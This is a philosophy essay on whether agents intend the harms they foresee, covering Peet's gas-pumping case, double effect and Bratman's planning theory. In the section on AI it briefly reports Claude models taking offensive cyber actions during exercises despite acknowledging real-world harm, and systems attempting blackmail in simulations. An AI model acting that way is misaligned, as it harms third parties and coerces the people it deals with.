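# Do AI systems and their developers intend the harms they foresee?

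## Intended effects and merely foreseen effects

To intend something is to aim at it, in acting or in planning to act. People also cause many effects that they expect but do not aim at. A surgeon who removes a tumour knows that the operation will leave a scar, and a city that builds an airport knows that the neighbours will sleep badly. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knowingly causes such an effect intends it, and the disagreement matters most when the effect is a grave harm. The question now arises for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems sometimes go ahead with a task after producing text that acknowledges a risk of harm, and companies release such systems expecting that some harm will follow.

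In *Contrastive Intentions*, the philosopher Andrew Peet (2023) describes a case in which a billionaire offers a man called Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. The only condition for payment is that the house fills with gas. Ben agrees and starts pumping, but he soon discovers a family inside and realises that they will die if he continues. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but stopping would cost him the fee, so he keeps pumping and the family dies. The puzzle is whether he intended to kill them.

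Ben's *end*, the thing he acts for, is the money. Filling the house with gas is his *means* of getting it. The deaths are neither his end nor his means, because under the contract Peet describes, he would have earned the same fee if the house had been empty. But Ben expects the deaths once he finds the family, so they are a *foreseen side effect*, which is an effect that the agent expects from an action but that is neither the end nor a means to it.

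Small changes to the story change how we classify the deaths. If Ben had never looked inside, he would have killed the family without foreseeing it, and few people would say he intended to. If the contract had required the family's deaths, they would have been his means, however much he regretted them. If he had taken the job because he hated the family, their deaths would have been an end. Peet's version is hard because Ben is certain the family will die, but their deaths do nothing to further his goal. An agent can also have weaker foresight than Ben, and may think a harm only probable or be sure that somebody will suffer without knowing who.

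### Three forms of intention

The word "intention" has several uses, and the question about Ben concerns only one of them. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the basis for much of the later work on the subject, begins by distinguishing intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Ben's story contains all three. After signing the contract but before reaching the house, he intends to pump gas there later. Once at work, he is pumping intentionally, and he is doing so with the intention of earning the fee.

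Whether Ben intended the deaths depends on what he was aiming at when he went on pumping after he found the family. If he had known about the family when he signed, we could ask the same about his plan. Whether he killed them *intentionally* is a separate question, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

Philosophers also disagree about what unites the three forms of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most now treat intention as a mental state and explain the other forms in terms of it. On this view, Ben pumps intentionally because his pumping carries out something he intends. Some followers of Anscombe instead hold that a person who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if nothing visible has happened yet. Ben's case is puzzling on both views.

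Anscombe's method helps distinguish means from side effects. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If asked why he is working the pump, Ben can answer that he is filling the house with gas. If asked why he is doing that, he can answer that he is earning three million dollars. Each answer gives an intention with which he does the previous thing. The series ends with his goal, the money, and does not include the deaths.

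Ben's answers don't prove what he intends, because a man who secretly wanted the family dead could give the same series. Anscombe herself asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. A philosopher can stipulate what Ben wants, but someone has to find out what a real agent wants, and the agent's own report is only one piece of evidence.

### Killing intentionally without intending to kill

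Peet compares the sentences "Ben intentionally killed the family" and "Ben intended to kill the family". To most people, the first sounds true and the second false. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found the same split when he surveyed lay people about similar cases.

The first sentence is appealing because Ben knew what his pumping would do, was free to stop, and chose not to. The killing was not an accident or a mistake. The second sentence seems wrong because it implies that Ben was trying to bring about the deaths. Peet points out that intending something involves being in some way in favour of it, and Ben is not in favour of killing the family. Nor is he committed to their deaths as he is committed to filling the house. In a longer version of the paper, Peet (2022) adds that Ben would not try to stop the family if they walked out.

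Yet a natural principle, which philosophers call the Simple View, holds that whoever does something intentionally must intend to do it. If that is right, Ben either intended to kill the family or did not kill them intentionally, and both conclusions are uncomfortable.

Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), rejects the Simple View, which holds that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it. In one of his examples, a man intends to run a marathon and believes that running it will wear down his sneakers. He does not intend to wear them down. One sign of this is that he gives no thought to how to do it, as he would to how to reach the track by nine if he intended to be there by then. If the sneakers were a family heirloom and he noticed them wearing down as he ran, Bratman thinks we would say that he wears them down intentionally. But the runner's plan would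 be the same, so he still would not intend to wear them down.

Bratman takes "he intended to" to describe a state of mind that shapes a person's further planning, and "intentionally" to classify actions. The classification depends on what the person intended, believed and cared about. Someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, as Ben intends to fill the house with gas, but not necessarily that thing. Bratman leaves the exact rule open. He wonders, for instance, whether the agent has to be aware of the side effect and not indifferent to it. So he explains how one of the two sentences about Ben could be true and the other false, without giving a full theory of when this happens.

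Anscombe would give up the first sentence instead. Peet adapted Ben from her example of a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. She imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her test he does not poison the inhabitants intentionally. The Stanford entry holds that the pumper in much the same case does poison them intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. Most people would surely say the same, and Peet concedes that it is hard to accept that someone could kill a family knowingly but unintentionally. But the two verdicts do not conflict about what the pumper *intended*, since neither makes the poisoning part of his aim.

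Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, proposed in *Methods of Ethics* that, in exact moral or legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence the agent foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for bad results they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire them. Criminal law has a narrower related concept, oblique intention, which covers results foreseen as practically certain. By Sidgwick's definition, Ben intended the deaths. Sidgwick's point about responsibility is good, but it does not require his definition. One can hold Ben fully responsible for killing the family and still want a word for the difference between him and a man whom the billionaire had paid to kill them.

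### The two bombers

Philosophers have discussed that difference at greatest length in connection with war. A *terror bomber* bombs civilians because their deaths will break the enemy's morale. A *tactical bomber* bombs a munitions factory to reduce the enemy's military strength, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians who live nearby. In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), Jonathan Bennett stipulates that the two raids are equal in every other respect. For example, each kills ten thousand civilians, and the two pilots are equally confident beforehand that their raids will do so. Any remaining difference must then lie in what the pilots intend.

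Both pilots directly cause the deaths. As Bennett remarks, it would be absurd to claim that the tactical bomber, who drops live bombs onto people's heads, merely allows them to die. The deaths play different roles in the two plans. The terror bomber needs them to make morale collapse. The tactical bomber's bombs destroy a factory and kill civilians, but only the factory's destruction helps him.

Bennett, following Anscombe, holds that a person's intentions depend on which of his beliefs explain what he does. Both bombers expect civilians to die, but only the terror bomber flies partly because of that expectation. Bennett shows that the pilots' feelings about the deaths do not distinguish them. The terror bomber may regret the deaths just as sincerely as the tactical bomber, and would gladly lower morale without killing anyone if he knew how. The tactical bomber has reason to welcome the news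 that many civilians have died, because it is evidence that his bombs hit the factory. So Ben's reluctance is not what makes the family's deaths a side effect.

The distinction became important because of a moral principle called *double effect*. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as one does not intend to kill and uses no more force than necessary. A traditional formulation sets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for permitting the harm is proportionately serious. Defenders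 of the principle use it to condemn terror bombing while allowing some tactical bombing.

The principle of double effect does not excuse every unintended harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain, because nothing in the situation justifies the death. Under the same principle, Ben was wrong to let a family die, whether or not he intended the deaths, because three million dollars is not a grave reason for doing so. Bennett grants that the two bombers have different intentions but says that he cannot find the moral difference this is supposed to make. A person can judge what an agent intended without deciding how much the intention matters.

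### The two questions about AI

If an AI system takes an action that it expects to cause harm, does the system intend the harm? If a company releases a system knowing that some harm will result, does the company intend it?

The first question now arises in real cases. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions while attempting exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although its output referred to a greater possibility of real-world harm. Anthropic also reported that the models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises. If solving the exercise was the model's aim, the harm resembles the deaths in Ben's case, which were a side effect of finishing the job. But if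 breaking into a system was both the harm and the way to solve the exercise, that harm may have been closer to a means.

Researchers who investigate such behaviour usually start with foresight. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers ask whether models that comply with harmful requests failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded. That is the difference between Ben before and after he finds the family. An answer would establish what the model expected but leave open what it intended.

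Some writers think it is a mistake to ask whether AI systems intend the harms they foresee. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that present systems have no intentions of their own, that people set their purposes, and that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them. Part of its argument is that manufacturers adjust a system when it fails to serve its purpose, as they would any tool. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, since employers also correct their staff, who do have intentions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues by contrast that AI agents already promote their own goals through decisions that nobody perfectly controls, and concludes that holding the people behind them accountable will not be enough. If the sceptics are right, present AI systems never intend the harms they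 cause, but whether their developers do is still an open question.

Even if AI systems have intentions, a system and its developer can intend different things, because an intention belongs to a particular agent and depends on that agent's ends and expectations. Peet does not say what the billionaire in Ben's case wanted. If he knew about the family and ordered the gas to get rid of them, he intended their deaths, even if Ben only foresaw them. Similarly, a company or its AI system can intend a harm that the other does not. *How to Count AIs* mentions simulations in which leading systems, faced with conflicting goals, attempted blackmail. If those systems intended anything, they intended the threat as a means, but it was not part of what their developers were trying to sell. Conversely, a company might build a product to injure someone and give it to a system that has no information about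 the victim.

A developer and its AI system can also foresee different harms. A company with many millions of users may be practically certain that its product will harm some of them, even though nothing in any single conversation would let the system predict it. In other cases, a conversation may give the system clear signs of a danger that nobody at the company had thought of.

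## What being committed to an outcome involves

When Peet denies that Ben is committed to the family's deaths, he draws on Bratman's planning theory of intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go.

Many earlier theories of intention began with action. When a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that raising it will get him one, his intention can seem to be nothing more than that desire and belief. Bratman begins instead with intentions for the future, and in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) he asks why people form them when they could decide everything at the last moment. One reason is that people often don't have time to deliberate when they have to act. The other is that deciding in advance helps them coordinate. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday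 can arrange the weekend around the flight, and a spouse can plan to meet the plane.

### Settling what to do

An intention is useful because it settles a practical question. Once a traveller has decided to fly on Sunday, she stops considering whether to go and plans how to get to the airport. She can still change her mind, but she normally won't reconsider unless something relevant changes.

A person can want to do something without being committed to doing it. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film tonight and knows that the local theatre is showing it, but stays at home with a novel. There is nothing odd about this. If she had intended to see the film, and still intended to when the time came, she would normally at least have tried to go. Desires can also conflict in ways that intentions should not. As Bratman points out, a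 person can sensibly want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

Predicting an outcome doesn't establish whether someone is committed to it. *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom, 2015) describes a father who cannot both attend a job interview and pick up his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. He believes that he will not pick up the child, yet he has not fully settled whether to. Someone can also intend an outcome without predicting it. Bratman imagines intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he may well forget. He still plans to stop, though he doesn't believe that he will.

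### The three roles

Bratman illustrates what this settled state involves with his own plan to fly to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan means he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he also intends to meet an old friend then, so he rules the limousine out before comparing prices or speed. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. He chooses a cab at six, and if he misses the first one, he will try to get another.

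Intentions therefore have three roles. They pose the problem of how to bring something about, they filter out options that conflict with it, and they lead the agent to keep track of progress and adjust. Each role implies something about what a person would do. If she intends an outcome, then for as long as she keeps that intention:

1. If she did not yet know how to bring the outcome about, she would look for a way.
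2. If she saw that an otherwise attractive option would prevent the outcome, she would not take it.
3. If she noticed that the outcome was not going to happen, she would change what she was doing so that it did.

Bratman expects such regularities to hold only when other things are equal, since people get tired and distracted. Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) analyses the same three roles in a formal logic that can serve as a specification for artificial agents.

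*Moore on Intention and Volition* (Bratman, 1994) uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which the roles of intention are missing. A driver steers into a tight parking spot, knowing she will scratch the next car. Like the marathon runner who expects to wear down his sneakers, she does not intend the damage. If she somehow missed the car, she would not go back to scratch it.

### The bombers' plans

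In Bratman's own version of the two bombers, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, the civilians are schoolchildren. The terror bomber targets their school, and the tactical bomber targets a munitions plant next door. The tactical bomber has worried a lot about the children's deaths but has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He needs to know when the school is full and which bombs will bring the building down. The tactical bomber has to answer similar questions about the plant, but his plan would be complete without answers to any questions about the school.

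Now suppose their commanders offer each bomber a night raid, which would be safer for the crew but would take place when the school is empty. The terror bomber cannot accept the offer and keep his plan, however much he values his own safety. The tactical bomber can accept it, and if he refuses, it will be for a reason to do with the plant, such as the difficulty of finding it in the dark.

Finally, suppose that the day before the raid, families move the children to a village in the hills. The terror bomber has to revise his plan, by following them or choosing another target, but the tactical bomber can fly as planned. If the enemy moved the plant's machinery instead, the tactical bomber would need a new target.

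The two pilots can be equally certain that children will die, and greater certainty would not change any of these answers. So a person can fully expect an outcome without being committed to it. Peet reaches the same conclusion about Ben, who does not need to find a way to kill the family, is free to take options that would spare them, and makes no effort to kill them.

In one sense, the tactical bomber has still made up his mind about the deaths, because he has decided to go ahead in spite of them. Rozeboom describes this attitude as a willingness to bear a foreseen harm, which is more than believing that the harm will occur but need not include a commitment to bringing it about. Some philosophers argue that choosing the raid with its deaths amounts to intending them. Bratman replies that one can choose a whole scenario without intending every part of it.

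### Bonuses, cover-ups and sudden acts

An agent can be pleased about an outcome that is only a side effect. Rozeboom imagines an employee who is considering asking for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She expects her request to distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she would like that too. The distraction may still be only a side effect, because she isn't looking for the most distracting way to ask and would ask even if her supervisor didn't need distracting.

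The same goes for a tactical bomber who hates the enemy's children and looks forward to their deaths. His hatred is appalling, but he does not intend their deaths if he would still bomb the plant after an evacuation, with no thought of pursuing the children. If he delays the raid until the school is full, he is arranging his conduct to secure the deaths, and they have become a second aim. The difficult case is a bomber who would delay if he could but has no chance to. He may already intend the deaths, or he may only want them and would form the intention if an opportunity came up. A single fact about what he would do cannot settle which, because strong desires, like intentions, lead people to take opportunities.

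Someone who covers up a harm can also seem committed to causing it when he intends only to hide it. Suppose a factory owner's waste kills fish in a river. He sends workers to collect the dead fish before dawn, turns down a contract that would bring inspectors to the site, and checks the number of deaths every day. He may seem committed to the deaths because they give him problems to solve, rule out some of his options and occupy his attention. But he is trying to hide the deaths, which he already causes without trying. If the fish began to survive, he would send the workers home rather than add more poison. His intention to conceal the deaths is still excellent evidence that he knew about them.

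Bratman points out that his marathon runner might use the wear on his sneakers to judge how far he has gone. The runner would then be tracking the wear and guiding his run by it, but he still would not intend to wear the sneakers down. Bratman concludes that such guidance does not prove an intention, though its absence counts against one. The three roles show commitment only if the agent directs its efforts at making the outcome happen.

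Sudden acts are the hardest for the theory. If someone unexpectedly throws Bratman a ball and he catches it, his hand follows the ball, but he does not search for means or rule out options. In 1984 he thought he would catch it intentionally, though perhaps without any intention. Ten years later he suggested that such an act might be voluntary and directed at a goal, yet neither intentional nor unintentional. He added that he would still be liable to punishment if he had punched someone in the nose just as spontaneously.

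It is strange to say that the puncher had no intention to hit anyone. The Stanford entry on intention credits John Searle with one remedy, which is to distinguish an intention for later from an *intention in action*, which a person can have without having planned anything. On this view the puncher intends to hit his victim, even though the first two roles hardly have time to matter. The third can still separate what he aims at from what he merely expects. If the victim ducked, the puncher would aim lower. If the victim's glasses fell off first, the puncher would not wait for the victim to put them back on so that he could break them.

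### Are the roles only for good planners?

The punch suggests the broader objection that Bratman may have described how well-organised people manage their plans rather than what it is to intend something. A careless terror bomber might never find out when the school is full, accept the night raid without seeing the problem, and miss the news of the evacuation, but he would still have set out to kill children.

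Bratman can answer this version because he explains intention through norms as well as regularities. The careless bomber violates the norms that apply to his own plan. Accepting a night raid on an empty school is a mistake given what he is trying to do, though it would not be one for a tactical bomber who did all the same things.

Bratman himself raises a deeper version of this objection. Anscombe remarked that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and this seems even more obviously true of intending. If the basic function of an intention is to move someone to act, its effects on planning might be secondary. Bratman replies with a case in which he plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He will be rewarded for hitting either target, but he knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. Because both targets are difficult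 to hit, it makes sense to try for each. But it would be irrational to *intend* to hit each, since he knows the two intentions cannot both succeed. So he must be trying to hit each target without intending to hit each. Unlike an intention, his effort to hit one target does not play the filtering role, because it does not rule out trying for the other.

This reply depends on the principle that a rational person's intentions must be able to succeed together, given what she believes. The legal philosopher Michael Moore suggested relaxing it, so that a person could sometimes rationally intend two things while knowing she could not achieve both. Bratman answers that the principle reflects a deeper fact about how intentions and beliefs work together in planning, and that relaxing the principle a little would not change that fact.

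He also concedes that desires and beliefs may be enough to explain how cats and mice pursue goals. But he claims that normal adult humans are planners, and that a theory which looks only at what humans share with mice will miss something central about human agency. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of people, but it limits how much the theory can explain about aiming in general. A cat that tramples the flowers while stalking a bird is after the bird and not the flowers, whether or not it has a plan. The difference between an aim and a by-product therefore seems more basic than planning. The three roles are better understood as signs of what a planner is aiming at, and they are good signs for the two bombers, who do plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models show them.

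According to the Stanford entry, the planning theory's rival, held by Anscombe's followers, also explains commitment. On this view, someone who intends to act is already on the way to acting. But the view implies the Simple View, so it has the same problem with Ben.

### Commitment and endorsement

For Bratman, every intention, however trivial, involves commitment. Alonso means something firmer by the word. He holds that a person is committed to an action when she intends it and also endorses reasons for it that she thinks are strong enough to outweigh various reasons against it.

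His main example is a man doodling in a coffee shop for no reason. The man intends to doodle, since he goes back to it after someone interrupts him to ask the time. But almost anything would make him stop, and when a likeable neighbour comes in, he puts down his pen to talk. Suppose instead that the neighbour is obnoxious, and the man realises he can avoid him by continuing to doodle. When his wife suggests leaving to run an errand, he asks to stay a little longer, though he would have agreed at once before. Because he now has a reason for doodling, he keeps his intention in circumstances where he would previously have dropped it.

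Commitment of this kind comes in degrees. Alonso describes two students who both intend to go to law school, Claire because she wants to defend vulnerable people and Harold because he thinks it would be nice to follow a family tradition. Each is invited to a favourite holiday spot during the summer when they need to study for the entrance exam. Claire declines, while Harold goes and gives up on law school.

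Alonso uses this to challenge the usual account of coordination. If someone plans to visit a museum on Saturday for no reason at all, a friend who knows this would be unwise to count on meeting him there, because he may drop the plan as soon as something else comes up. Alonso suspects that philosophers often credit intention with a reliability that comes from the reasons behind it. He is probably right, since Bratman's travellers and runners do seem to have good reasons for their plans. But his point is about how long an intention will last, and an intention to harm someone can be brief. A terror bomber who would turn back as soon as his co-pilot objected still intends to kill the children until he hears an objection.

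People can also intend a harm without endorsing any reason for it. Alonso discusses the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's case of someone in a spiteful mood who resolves to burn a roommate's books without thinking it good or justified in any way. This person is not committed in Alonso's sense, but plainly intends to destroy the books.

The tactical bomber is committed, in Alonso's sense, to the raid but not to the children's deaths. He has judged that his reasons for bombing the plant outweigh those deaths, so he will keep going where a less determined pilot would stop. His determination does not make the deaths part of his aim, because if the children left, he would still have all his reasons for the raid and would lose his main reason to hesitate.

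## The argument that choosing an action means intending all its expected effects

The tactical bomber worries about the children, concludes that destroying the plant is worth their deaths, and takes off. Someone might object that he has decided on the raid with the deaths included, and that people surely intend what they decide on. Peet sets out this argument for Ben. In steps, it runs:

1. If an agent knows that an action will have a certain effect, seriously considers that effect and decides on the action anyway, he decides to bring about the effect too.
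2. If a rational agent decides to do something, he intends to do it.
3. Ben knew that more pumping would kill the family, seriously considered this, and decided to keep pumping.
4. So Ben decided to kill the family and, if he is rational, he intended to kill them.

Sidgwick reached the same conclusion by proposing a definition of "intention", whereas this argument relies on what deciding and intending ordinarily involve. Rozeboom notes that if rational people intended every harm they weighed, only an irrational person could meet double effect's condition that the harm be unintended.

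### Deciding on the whole package

Bratman accepts that a decision covers all the effects the agent expects, mainly because he thinks denying this would be dishonest. If Ben told himself that he had decided only to pump gas, and that the deaths were just something that would happen, Bratman would accuse him of a kind of bad faith. Once Ben has thought about the family, he is choosing between a future with the fee and the deaths and a future with neither.

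Bratman also warns against a strategy he calls Divide and Ignore, in which a person notices each drawback of an option, sets it aside, and never weighs the drawbacks together. A house buyer might dismiss the damp, then the traffic, then the long commute, and end up with a house she would have rejected had she considered all three at once.

Rozeboom replies that she could avoid this mistake just by forming a belief about all the costs together. His own argument for holistic decisions starts from the purpose of deliberation. People are unsettled while they deliberate because they are not yet willing to accept the costs of any of their options, and a decision is supposed to end that state. The father who chooses the job interview, and merely predicts that his child will be left at school, is still not quite settled.

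Rozeboom points out that discovering a serious cost after making a decision can reopen the question. Discovering a cost means coming to believe in it, so if belief were enough to reconcile someone to the cost, the discovery would not unsettle her. Besides predicting a cost, then, someone making a decision must be willing to bear it, a willingness the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called "deliberate toleration". Conclusions about facts don't require this. A detective who concludes that the butler did it doesn't have to tolerate the evidence that pointed to the gardener.

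This is a good argument that Ben must accept the deaths if he is to be settled on pumping. It is less clear that he must decide to *bring them about*, as the argument against him requires. Someone who rents a flat above a bar decides to put up with the noise, but she doesn't decide that there should be noise. The comparison is imperfect, because the bar makes the noise while Ben does the killing himself. Still, accepting a result is different from deciding to produce it, and Rozeboom moves quickly from one to the other. If Ben has decided only to pump the gas and accept the deaths, it follows only that he intends to pump the gas and accept the deaths, which nobody would dispute.

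The premise is also awkward because it covers only effects that the agent seriously considers. It therefore applies to the tactical bomber who agonised over the children but not to a colleague who knew about them and never thought about them. It would be strange if only the first pilot intended the deaths, just because that pilot was more conscientious.

### Intending what one decides on

Many philosophers think that deciding to do something is the same as forming an intention to do it. A decision settles the question of what to do, and an intention is the state of having settled it, much as a belief is the state of having settled a question of fact. Peet adds that it is hard to make sense of a request to decide to do something without intending to do it.

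He also appeals to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. It is equally a reason to decide to drink, whereas one would expect the reasons for deciding and intending to differ here if the two were separate.

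McGuire (2016), in *Can one decide to do something without forming an intention*, reports that people tend to agree that an agent decided to produce a side effect but disagree that he intended to. In McGuire's example, a company chairman starts a profitable programme that he knows will increase carbon dioxide emissions, although he would prefer that it did not.

*Deciding Without Intending* (Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) tested the finding in five experiments. When 106 participants could tick any descriptions of the chairman that applied, 61 ticked that he decided to increase emissions and 14 that he intended to. The final experiment used five new stories. In one, a driver takes a slower road to see the sunset, knowing that he will be late for a dinner. Across the five stories, 73% of participants said that the agent decided on the side effect and 48% that he intended it.

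In another of their experiments, however, only 12 of 104 participants chose the description on which the chairman decided to start the programme and *decided* to cause environmental damage. The others chose the one on which he decided to start it and *knew* that it would cause the damage. Nolte and colleagues note that people may think both descriptions are true and prefer one. But the result suggests that some people who say the chairman "decided" to increase emissions mean only that he went ahead knowingly. They may doubt that a decision covers the whole package of an action and its expected effects, rather than that people intend what they decide on. In the final experiment, the largest group, 112 of 261, attributed both the decision and the intention. The surveys make it unlikely that "decide" and "intend" are synonyms, but they cannot show which premise is false.

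### The Simple View

The Simple View, that people intend whatever they do intentionally, implies more directly that Ben intended to kill the family, because he killed them intentionally. Peet suggests that the view seems obvious partly because it follows from two natural thoughts: that what people do intentionally is what they choose to do, and that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it.

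The Simple View faces a problem even in cases without side effects. Peet discusses a case from Ben Bronner and Simon Goldstein in which Millie posts a bomb to a house, intending to kill either Mr Smith or Ms Smith. Mr Smith opens the package and dies. Millie killed him intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that she intended to kill *him*, because killing Ms Smith would have suited her just as well.

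Bratman's example of two video games raises a similar problem for the Simple View. A player tries to hit a target in each game, knowing that he can't hit both. If he hits one after great effort, he hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. He had the same attitude to the other target, so he must have intended to hit that one too. The view therefore implies that his strategy was irrational, although it was sensible.

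The legal philosopher R. A. Duff gives a further reason for doubt. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, he imagines crossing a snow-covered lawn, knowing that he will mark the snow. He thinks it would normally be wrong to say that he marks it intentionally. But if there were some reason to leave the snow unmarked, he would mark it intentionally, because people could then ask him to justify doing so. For Duff, to say that someone did a thing intentionally is to hold him responsible for it. The walker's aim is the same in both cases, so whether he marks the snow intentionally cannot depend on his aim alone.

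These cases make the Simple View hard to accept as it stands. But rejecting it does not answer the longer argument, which does not use the idea of doing something intentionally.

### Harman and Goetz on smaller decisions

Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), denies that a decision covers all the expected effects of the chosen action. He thinks decisions should stay as close as possible to the simplest case, in which a person chooses an end and some means to it. Ben can keep track of the deaths by believing they will happen, and adding them to his decision would take mental effort for no benefit.

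In a review of Harman's book, Feldman (1989) agrees that people need not consider every effect they could foresee, since there is always more to find out. But he objects that saving effort does not excuse ignoring the value of effects they have already foreseen. Harman could grant this and say that Ben should weigh the deaths before he decides, but need not include them in the decision itself. Harman would still have to answer Rozeboom's argument that believing a bad effect will happen does not reconcile anyone to it.

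Stewart Goetz reaches a similar position without appealing to mental effort. According to Rozeboom, Goetz holds that a decision includes only the features of an action that the agent takes to count in its favour, because only those can explain why he chose it. Ben's decision would include the fee but not the deaths. This fits with Bennett's point that a person's intentions depend on which of his beliefs explain what he does. Rozeboom objects that a decision must also reflect the considerations against the action, since the agent weighed those too.

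Goetz's proposal also has trouble with welcome side effects. The employee who asks for the Fourth of July off would be glad if her request distracted her supervisor. If she counts the distraction as a reason to ask, Goetz allows her decision to include it. He also accepts something very close to the claim that people intend what they decide on. She would then intend the distraction, even if she would do nothing to secure it. So the proposal can explain why Ben does not intend a harm he regrets, but it may have to count some merely welcome side effects as intended.

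### Bratman's policies

Bratman accepts that decisions are holistic but denies that people intend everything they decide on. He thinks a person's standing policies can filter parts of the chosen scenario out of her intentions. Ben might have a policy against killing innocent people, and an intention to kill the family would conflict with it. He could therefore choose the whole scenario but intend all of it except killing the family.

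Peet objects that policies have exceptions. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt can leave it off in special circumstances without giving up the policy. Ben might treat this killing as an exception, and then his policy would no longer keep the deaths out of his intentions. Peet also doubts that filtering can make Ben consistent. If Ben has a policy against killing innocents and knowingly chooses to kill some, he seems inconsistent whatever he leaves out of his intentions.

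The point about exceptions is the more damaging of the two. Ben may well be inconsistent, but he could still have caused the deaths as a side effect. Rozeboom raises the more serious difficulty that people often have no relevant policy at all. Bratman's marathon runner presumably has no policy against wearing down his sneakers, yet he does not intend to wear them down. A version of Ben with no scruples about killing would not need to look for ways to kill the family either. Policies might explain a few cases, but they can't be what generally separates side effects from intended effects.

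Bratman can still use the three roles of intention to show that Ben is not committed to the deaths as he is to filling the house. But Bratman lacks a general explanation of why a rational person's intentions include only part of what she has decided on.

### Rozeboom's qualified intentions

Rozeboom tries to supply one. He argues that a person must already connect an action with some end to deliberate about it at all. When the employee considers asking for the holiday, she thinks of the request as a way to see her son's parade. This involves more than believing that the request would serve that end, or wanting it to, since she may believe and want the same about distracting her supervisor. He concludes that she has a *qualified intention*: to ask for the day off in order to watch the parade, provided that she decides to ask.

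Rozeboom supports this with a variation on the case. Suppose it is three o'clock, she must make the request in person by five, and the journey takes two hours. She would be irrational to keep deliberating without intending to set off now. He thinks this is because she already provisionally intends to make the request.

When she decides to ask, the condition is met and her qualified intention becomes an ordinary one, still only about the request and the parade. Her decision covers more, because in making it she also has to accept any costs she noticed. On this account, Ben considers pumping as a way to earn the fee. When he decides to continue, he intends only to pump for the fee, although his decision also includes the deaths. Rozeboom can therefore explain why decisions and intentions always overlap but usually don't match.

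Peet's main objection is that Rozeboom must deny that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning, which Peet calls a "bitter pill". This denial is easier to accept than it sounds, because Rozeboom agrees that deliberation produces intentions. He denies only that intentions resolve what the person was torn about. He thinks decisions do that, while intentions guide what she does next. Philosophers who think that a single state does both will resist this, but side effects are a good reason to separate decisions from intentions. Ben had to come to terms with the deaths before he could continue, but afterwards he didn't have to do anything to bring them about except keep pumping.

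Peet also questions Rozeboom's claim that leaving side effects out of intentions saves effort, since Ben has to accept the deaths whether or not he intends them. Rozeboom answers that someone who intends an effect must be ready to take further steps if necessary. If Ben intended the deaths and learned that the gas was too weak to kill, he would have to find something stronger, which he would not have to do if he merely accepted them. Peet's objection works only for a kind of intention that places few new demands on the agent, and whether such a kind exists is part of their disagreement.

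A more important weakness seems to be that Rozeboom does not explain what makes something an aim in the first place. He explains what people intend in terms of the ends they assign to their options, and he explains assigning an end as a kind of provisional intention. This describes only how the difference between aims and side effects carries over from deliberation into action.

### Chisholm's stag and king

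In 1970, Roderick Chisholm accepted part of the conclusion that these philosophers try to avoid. Under his "principle of the diffusiveness of intention", which Duff quotes, a rational person who acts intending to bring about one thing, and believes that in doing so he will also bring about another, intends to bring about the two together. Suppose a hunter shoots at a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king. On Chisholm's view, he intends that the stag and the king both die. He does not intend the king's death by itself, but it is at least part of what he intends.

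Chisholm's principle is weaker than Sidgwick's. Boyle and Sullivan (1977) point out in *The diffusiveness of intention principle* that Sidgwick would say the hunter intends the king's death itself. They also offer a counterexample to Chisholm in which the agent struggles against the effect he foresees. A similar case would be a mourner who gives a eulogy, certain that he will cry, and fights back his tears throughout. By Chisholm's principle, he acts with the intention of speaking and crying, even though he is trying as hard as he can to speak without crying.

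Chisholm also considered the view that such effects are "consented to but not intended". This fits Ben better, and it is close to the willingness that Rozeboom thinks every decision requires. But "consent" may sound too mild, as if Ben were only letting the killing happen rather than doing it himself. Duff has a useful alternative, which is to say that Ben intends to fill the house with gas *despite* the fact that this will kill the family. This description of Ben's intention includes the deaths, but as a reason against acting that he overrode.

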